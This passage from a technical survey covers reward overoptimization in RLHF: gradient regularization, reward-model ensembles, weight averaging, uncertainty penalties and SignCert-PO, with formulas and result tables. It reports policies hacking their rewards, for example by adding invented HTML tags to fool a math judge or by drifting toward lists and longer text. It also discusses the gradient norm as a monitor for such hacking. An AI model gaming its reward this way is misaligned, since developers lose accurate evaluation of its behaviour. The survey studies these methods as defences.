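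Their measurements during training fit the explanation. With Pythia 1B, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) spiked after each reset while the reward climbed, then fell once the reward levelled off. The reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell with it, as did sharpness, measured as the largest drop in score among 32 random changes to the weights. Longer rounds gave better results, as expected if the policy finds flatter regions only after the reward stops rising. These quantities moved together over time, but that doesn't prove that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

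### Penalizing the gradient directly

Resets reach flat regions indirectly and need many steps. Ackermann and colleagues therefore also tried gradient regularization, which needs no reference policy:

maximize J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, φ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, narrow or broad, so the penalty must work by keeping the policy off steep slopes on the way there.

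Computing the penalty's exact gradient would require second derivatives. The algorithm estimates it from two ordinary gradients. It samples and scores a batch of responses, then computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, which is −J. It shifts the weights by a small multiple ε of g₁, in the direction that makes the loss worse, and computes a second gradient g₂ on the same responses. After restoring the original weights, it updates them using

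g = g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

In the mathematics experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so in the published pseudocode g equals g₂, and the policy learns from the gradient at slightly worse weights. This adds little to the training time because generating responses takes most of it. In one setup, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06.

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference responses on an instruction-following dataset. The GSM8K figures are accuracies on school math problems after training with a language model as the judge.

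| Method | AlpacaFarm 0.5B | AlpacaFarm 1.5B | AlpacaFarm 3B | GSM8K 0.5B | GSM8K 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

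Gradient regularization had the best result in every column, but resets did worse than a plain KL penalty on AlpacaFarm at 1.5B and 3B. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline, including the reward model, three times. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets came last in two runs but first in the run with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses, so these win rates would not reveal errors in its preferences.

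The GSM8K judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer but was still easy to fool. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy raised its score by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B policy lost nearly all its accuracy. The 0.5B figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, but each 1.5B figure comes from one run. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, so a better-tuned KL penalty might narrow the gap.

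When a rule-based check replaced the judge, gradient regularization raised accuracy from 52.1% without a penalty to 56.2% at 0.5B, and from 72.9% to 75.7% at 1.5B. The benefit was therefore much larger when the reward was easy to exploit.

Gradient regularization did not do as well on TL;DR. In single runs with Pythia 1B, reported in an appendix, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. Those runs tested details of the algorithm and may have differed in length, but they provide no evidence that explicit regularization can replace resets on that task. The largest policy in any of these experiments had 3 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether either method works on much larger models.

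### The gradient norm as a sign of hacking

Developers can monitor the gradient norm without human labels or a gold reward. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the 0.5B policy on GSM8K without a penalty, the norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. Developers could treat such a rise as a reason to check the policy's responses or stop training.

The norm also spiked after every reset in the TL;DR runs, and the policy went on to improve, so a rise alone doesn't mean hacking has begun. A low norm doesn't rule out hacking either, because a policy at a flat but wrong optimum would also have a low norm.

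## Ensembles and weight averaging of reward models

The methods so far mostly restrain the policy and take the reward model's scores as given. Ensembles instead change the scores by training several reward models and combining their outputs. Developers hope that when one model scores a response too highly, the others will not.

An ensemble is also a practical way to approximate the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, because its separately trained networks are a small sample of the reward functions that fit the comparisons.

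### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If k reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_k, the combined score is one of

- the mean, r̄ = (1/k) Σ r_i
- the minimum, min r_i
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i − r̄)²

The mean is not pessimistic, because a single very high score can still raise it. The minimum avoids overrating a response as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. The third rule penalizes disagreement, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

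The table applies the rules to three responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Fools one model | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Fools every model | 6.6, 6.7, 6.8, 6.9, 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The response that one model overrates scores higher than the honest response under the mean but lower under the other two rules. None of the three rules helps against the response that all five models overrate.

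These comparisons make sense only if the models' scores share a common zero. The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix this zero, so it can differ between models on every prompt. If the fifth model's scores were all 10 lower, the minimum would be −7.4 for the honest response and −3.2 for the one the fifth model overrates, so the minimum rule would select the wrong response. The variance rule fails in the same way. The mean would fall by 2 for both responses, leaving their order unchanged.

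Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set the zero point of the reward scale by adding η · (r⁺ + r⁻)² to each pair's loss, with η = 0.01. This pulls the two scores in a pair towards summing to zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need this correction.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from a single formula. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a distribution p that the ensemble's scores sample. An imaginary adversary can replace p with a worse distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

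min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the policy's KL coefficient for simplicity, though they note that the two can differ.

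The variance rule can be very inaccurate when the scores are not normally distributed. For the response that fools one model, the exact formula gives 2.3 at β = 1, while the variance rule gives 1.2, which is lower than any model's score. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 2.0 and the variance rule gives −15.1. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. But a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71% even when the distribution is normal, and a small β magnifies this error. Coste and colleagues got their best results with best-of-n at λ = 0.5. For the KL coefficient of 0.01 they used in PPO, the variance rule would give λ = 50.

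The same paper shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. A Bayesian derivation from the KL-penalized objective gives a score of β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is at least as high as the mean reward, so disagreement would raise a response's score. Disagreement is penalized only when the adversary is included. The adversary is an assumption, though a reasonable one, because optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates. The paper does not compare the resulting rules experimentally.

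### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues followed the synthetic setup of Gao and colleagues, using open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. In some experiments they also randomly reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

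Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the single-model average by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The percentage gains depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point, and they look more impressive than the win rates. In the same noisy-label experiment, each of the three rules chose a response with a higher gold score than a single model's choice about 58% of the time. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance rule.

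Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. The ensembles remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

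The penalty seems to have worked by limiting disagreement between the models. When the policy trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, as one would expect if the policy were finding responses that only some of the models overrated. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. Going from three models to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little.

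Choosing the single model with the lowest validation loss would not have been a substitute for an ensemble. The 44-million-parameter model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

All of those ensembles started from the same pretrained model. To test how much this limits their diversity, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were TL;DR Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, and factually consistent news summaries.

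The reward models had similar accuracy in ordinary validation. On TL;DR, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining picked the same one 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models with different pretraining.

Reward models with the same pretraining also shared more of their errors. When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Rescoring with models that shared the same pretraining therefore revealed only about half as much overestimation as rescoring with models that did not.

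Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five models that differed in pretraining seed with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning seed. The table shows how often the best-of-n response beat one from the fine-tuned policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles used the mean rule, and n was 64 for TL;DR and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
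|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of seeds. On TL;DR, the win rate of the 3-billion-parameter ensemble whose members had different pretraining ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean.

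Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from the reference policy, and some of them overoptimized. These are the larger model's average scores for dialogue policies trained against the 220-million-parameter reward models, again with the mean rule:

| KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
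| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Ensembles maintained their score at weaker penalties than a single model did, but their score still fell once the penalty was weak enough. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the benefit of different pretraining was less consistent. On TL;DR at a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.36 and 2.37, while a single model scored 1.73.

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' outputs that went far beyond anything in the preference data. They found several that the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent:

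- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data.
- TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely but also made the summaries less specific.

In each case, policies trained against the individual models generally drifted in the same direction. The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and copying, and every model extended these preferences to summaries unlike any in the data. Disagreement between models is a good indicator of uncertainty about close comparisons, but it tends to understate uncertainty about responses far from the training data.

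### Why the two verdicts differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only mitigate it. Both found that ensembles usually beat single models. Their conclusions probably differ mainly because the errors came from different sources and different judges evaluated the results.

Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the noise had no pattern that every model could learn. Much of the error probably varied with the seed, and an ensemble can reduce that kind of error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for dialogue and TL;DR summarization. If people slightly prefer longer summaries, every reward model can learn to overvalue length, whatever its seed.

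In the synthetic setup, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so if it overvalued lists, adding lists would count as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their evaluations. They had trained their larger T5 judge on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

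Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL coefficient, while Coste and colleagues tracked the scores over a run. This difference in training seems less important, since the ensembles in the synthetic setup stayed stable over 10,000 steps.

### Why an ensemble cannot measure its shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses shared errors. Suppose each model's error on a response is c + u_i, where c is common to all k models and the u_i are independent with equal variance. Then

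variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k, and

expected disagreement = (k − 1)/k · Var(u).

The expected disagreement doesn't depend on the common error c. With five models and Var(u) = 1, it is 0.8 whether Var(c) is 0 or 1, but the variance of the mean's error is 0.2 when Var(c) = 0 and 1.2 when Var(c) = 1.

Adding more models therefore has limited value. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, an ensemble of k models reduces the error variance only as much as

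k / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

independent models would. At ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine language-model judges, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

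Analyzing the scores alone cannot recover the shared error. Suppose all five models give lists an extra point. Either lists are worth that point or every model overrates them by that amount. Both explanations predict the same scores, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the ensemble or a further assumption. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies between responses.

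If a developer measures the models' errors against one noisy outside judge, the judge's noise looks like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab remove this noise by using two outside judges with independent errors. They multiply the error measured against one judge by the error measured against the other, so the judges' noise averages out. But independent judges are hard to find for open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab's two outside reward models, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

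We can detect some shared error without outside labels if we also assume that correct judgments don't contradict one another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studies probes that read judgments from models' internal activations, and counts the contradictions that different models share, which gives a lower bound on their shared error. But this method misses errors that are consistent with one another, which could include a steady preference for longer answers.

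The shared error also limits how much averaging can reduce overestimation when a developer searches for high-reward responses. If the errors have light tails and v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean reward, the response chosen by best-of-n has an expected overestimate of at most √(2v log n), excluding any constant error shared by all responses to the prompt. For n = 1,000 and models with an error variance of 1, this bound is 3.7 for a single model, 1.7 for five independent models and 2.9 for five models with ρ = 0.5.

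Afrin and Shihab tested six rules for combining five judges to choose among up to 32 answers from a small language model to school math problems. With 32 answers, the mean chose a correct one on 12 of 120 test problems, and the minimum and variance-penalized rules did so on 13. None of the six rules was reliably better than the mean. Five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. This was a weak test of the rules, because only about 37% of the test problems had any correct answer to choose.

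### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of k reward models needs k times the memory and computation to score a response. At two bytes per parameter, five 7-billion-parameter models take up 70 gigabytes instead of 14. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this cost by averaging the models' weights into one reward model:

φ_WARM = (1/k) Σ φ_i.

WARM (weight averaged reward models) trains k reward models from the same pretrained model. The training runs use different data orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout rates, and can start from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run.

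Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useless network, because networks are nonlinear and two of them can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. WARM relies on linear mode connectivity, the property that a model with weights interpolated between those of two others is at least as accurate as the corresponding average of their accuracies. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this property for reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but it fails for networks trained from scratch. WARM therefore cannot use different pretraining seeds, the source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

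For models whose weights are close, averaging weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging outputs. Ramé and colleagues argue that the remaining difference favours WARM when labels are noisy. In their simplified two-layer model, each training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. Averaging the outputs of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to p. Averaging the weights makes it proportional to p², because the average shrinks the feature once in the layer that extracts it and again in the layer that uses it. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn counts about 20 times as much as one that 20% of runs learn, compared with 4.5 times for an ordinary ensemble.

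This suppresses quirks of individual runs, including memorized labeling mistakes. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than the ordinary ensemble and was slightly more accurate on summaries from new models. But a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, so WARM does not reduce a shared preference for length.

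"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tested its method on the TL;DR summarization dataset, with preference labels from PaLM-L, a large language model. According to PaLM-L, a policy trained against the weight average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model 79.4% of the time. During training, the policy's score from a separate, larger reward model rose and then collapsed, as usual. Averaging more models delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed it further without raising the peak score, possibly because the extra four were less accurate.

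PaLM-L both labeled the training data and judged the policies, so the win rate doesn't reveal errors in its preferences. The evidence that WARM beats an ordinary ensemble is also limited. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods with only two models rather than six, and WARM did better. Weight averaging produces only one score, so a developer can't apply the minimum or variance rule or use disagreement between models as a warning sign.

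### Ensembles on a shared backbone

Another way to save memory is to keep separate scores but share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one language model with three final layers that each produce a score, and took the minimum. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, PPO reached a similar gold reward to the one it reached with a full ensemble of three models. The shared version needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each member of the full ensemble.

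In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) froze the backbone and trained a separate set of small matrices for each ensemble member. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), often trains less than 1% of a model's parameters. Members that differed only in their random starting values gave poor estimates of uncertainty, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. To increase diversity, they stacked the members' matrices and added a training term that favors a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. For a matrix of a given overall size, this norm is larger when the members' weights point in different directions. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores and kept a KL penalty. They report that this reduced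 overoptimization and raised the gold reward on summarization and dialogue.

Ensemble members with different weights can still make the same errors, and members that share a backbone also share its representation of every response. Ahmed and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement between final layers on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the reward model's error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their results were better because they used more open-ended questions instead of summaries. But their gold reward model came from the same OPT family as the proxy, so the comparison could not detect any errors the two may share.

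## Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model

Ensembles that share a backbone save memory, but they still compute several scores for every response the policy samples. Estimating uncertainty from one reward model, using features it already produces, takes less compute. The estimate is useful only if it is larger where the reward model is wrong, which is often not the case even for ensembles.

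### How well disagreement predicts error

A reward model's prediction of which of two responses people will prefer can be uncertain for two reasons. People may disagree about the pair, which more data won't change (aleatoric uncertainty), or the training data may contain too few similar comparisons (epistemic uncertainty). Penalties on uncertain rewards are mainly meant to reflect epistemic uncertainty.

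In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. They made copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all of its weights on a random half of a set of summary comparisons. They treated the probabilities from a reward model trained on all the human labels as the truth, and sampled the ensemble's training labels from them.

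The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, so even the larger ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variance. In a separate test with human labels, a reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen by disagreement was no more accurate than one trained on the same number chosen at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, however, so it captured total uncertainty much better than epistemic uncertainty.

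Gleave and Irving suspected that copies of one pretrained model are too similar to disagree when they are wrong. They tested only on summarization, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Adapters as a half-way case

In the LoRA ensemble of Zhai and colleagues, the five sets of small matrices (adapters) amount to 4.53% of the parameters of a 350-million-parameter model and 1.25% of those of a 7-billion-parameter model. With plain adapters, disagreement among the ensemble members rose quickly until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50 nats. After that, it barely distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized policies. With the added diversity term, disagreement kept rising as optimization continued.

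Even with diverse adapters, a policy trained on their mean score overoptimized on the summarization task. Penalizing disagreement among the adapters prevented this but also lowered the proxy score, and Zhai and colleagues caution that the penalty may discourage good but unusual responses.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty without extra models or adapters. A reward model's last layer usually computes the score as the dot product of a feature vector e(x, y) and a weight vector w. The method treats the features as reliable, because they come largely from pretraining, and the weights as uncertain, because they come only from the preference data.

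They first add up the features of all N responses in that data:

M = λI + Σ e_i e_iᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the small constant λ ensures that M has an inverse. The uncertainty of a new response is then

U(x, y) = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ),

where b sets the overall scale. Suppose that 10,000 training responses have one feature, 25 have another, none has both, and each feature has size 1. Ignoring λ, a new response with only the common feature has an uncertainty of 0.01b, and one with only the rare feature has an uncertainty of 0.2b. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once before training. With 4,096 features, each estimate then takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible beside running a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

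Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward model's error is at most the uncertainty estimate U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The constant accounts for errors in the features, which the method ignores.

A weakness of the matrix M is that it counts how often a feature appeared, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences within a pair. If both responses in every pair had a feature, the estimated uncertainty about its weight would be low even though the comparisons contained no information about it. The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues avoids this because it uses the differences.

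### Penalizing the policy instead of each response

One could subtract U from every response's score, as ensemble methods do with disagreement. Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, instead penalizes the policy as a whole. Like the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, it judges a policy by the worst weight vector in an ellipsoid, here a confidence set around the trained weights ŵ:

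(w − ŵ)ᵀ M (w − ŵ) ≤ b².

AdvPO measures rewards relative to a set of acceptable baseline responses and keeps the usual KL penalty. Let g be the policy's average features minus those of the baseline responses. The worst case then has a simple formula:

min over w of wᵀg = ŵᵀg − b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ).

By the triangle inequality, AdvPO's policy-level penalty is never larger than the average per-response penalty, and it can be smaller because reward errors can cancel across responses. Suppose the data contain little information about formality, and half of the policy's responses are more formal than the baseline while the other half are less formal by the same amount. An error in the weight on formality overrates one half by as much as it underrates the other, so the policy's average reward is unaffected. AdvPO therefore applies no penalty, but a per-response penalty applies to both halves, as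 if the reward model could overrate formality and informality at once. If the policy moved entirely to the more formal responses, the two penalties would be equal.

To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. During PPO, U generally rose as the proxy and gold scores moved apart. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less reliably, particularly on TL;DR summarization. AdvPO prevented the decline in gold reward seen with PPO without a KL penalty.

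They then trained on human preferences and compared the policies' responses. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts disagreed or it declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; ties make up most of the rest.

| Opponent | Dialogue: won–lost | TL;DR: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with baseline responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
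| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| LoRA ensemble | 65.5%–19% | 84%–16% |
| AdvPO without baseline responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

Much of the gain on TL;DR came from the baseline responses. In the second row, which isolates the effect of uncertainty better, AdvPO's lead is a little under two standard errors on each dataset, and the datasets had only 200 and 100 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose the PPO checkpoint with the highest proxy reward, but for AdvPO they avoided checkpoints where uncertainty kept rising, so some of AdvPO's advantage could come from better early stopping. The ensemble's members were less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model, so the results don't show that AdvPO beats an ensemble of full-sized models.

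### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also learn to report its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, add a second output, so that each response has a normal distribution of rewards with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ becomes

P(y₁ over y₂) = E[ σ(z) ], with z normal, mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂².

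Their model (PURM) trains on ordinary preference pairs by maximizing this probability. A smaller variance raises the probability when the preferred response has the higher mean, and a larger variance raises it when the preferred response has the lower mean. The model therefore learns large variances for the kinds of pairs it often gets wrong.

Penalizing s directly worked worse in reinforcement learning than a measure of overlap. For two responses, the overlap is

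√( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) ),

and a response's uncertainty u is its average overlap with up to a million recently sampled responses. The policy trains on μ − λu.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers to GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps with PURM at λ = 10, at 49.1% after 640 steps with a standard reward model, and at 50.3% after 896 steps with the best of three ensemble rules. Setting λ to 0 gave about the same results as the standard model, and at λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The paper gives no error bars for these results.

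The overlap measure barely penalizes a response whose score is far from all the others, because it overlaps with none of them. Suppose every standard deviation is 1 and the recent responses all have a mean of 0. At λ = 10, a response that scores 2 has a penalty of 6.1, but one that scores 6 has a penalty of only 0.1. A policy that found an extreme error in the reward model would therefore escape the penalty almost entirely. The measure detects when the reward model can't distinguish between responses, which is different from detecting when its score is wrong.

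### Novelty detection for best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that reinforcement learning researchers use to encourage exploration. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The predictor should be accurate on familiar kinds of response and inaccurate on unusual ones, so they subtract its squared error from the score:

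adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. The predictor needs prompts but no human labels.

They trained it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to GSM8K problems, and also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, then the accuracy at n = 512.

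| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and novelty penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large n. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best.

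Reproducing the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features barely helped, so the signal depends on what the reward model has learned. A more powerful predictor also did worse, because it could reproduce the features of unusual responses too.

Some of the benefit probably comes from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final-answer marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer with the marker moved from 976th to first. Favoring familiar formats helps when the test requires one, but may not help on open-ended questions, where a better answer can look unusual.

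### Testing the sign of each update

In GRPO, training makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest error in the reward model's last layer that could turn an increase in a response's likelihood into a decrease, or vice versa.

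Let A_j be response j's score minus the group average (its advantage), h_j its features and h̄ the group's average features. Changing the last layer's weights by a vector δ changes the advantage by δᵀ(h_j − h̄). The shortest δ that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

A response has a fragile sign if its score is close to the average score or its features are far from the average features. The algorithm, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, setting ε so that a chosen share of the batch, between 10% and 50%, has Δ_j below ε. The multiplier is negative for those responses, which reverses their updates. The table shows this calculation for three responses from a larger group, with ε = 0.6.

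| Advantage | Distance of features from average | Δ | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| −1.0 | 4 | 0.25 | −1.4 | 1.4 |

The second response has a high score but unusual features, and the policy learns to avoid it, as intended. The third is just as unusual and scores below average, yet the algorithm encourages it most strongly of the three. Setting negative multipliers to zero would prevent this, but Ono and colleagues do not do so. Because ε depends on the batch, the algorithm also reverses the same share of updates regardless of how accurate the reward model is.

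It nevertheless did well in experiments with gold reward models. The table shows win rates against the datasets' reference responses.

| Task and policy | Starting model | GRPO variant | Ensemble | Dai and colleagues' method | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
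| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, although its lead was small in three of them. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the gold model's judgments on the evaluation prompts, which a developer could not do. SignCert-PO's large gain for Pythia 1B came mostly from avoiding a decline late in training. The GRPO variant's win rate peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, so perfect early stopping would have recovered most of the difference.

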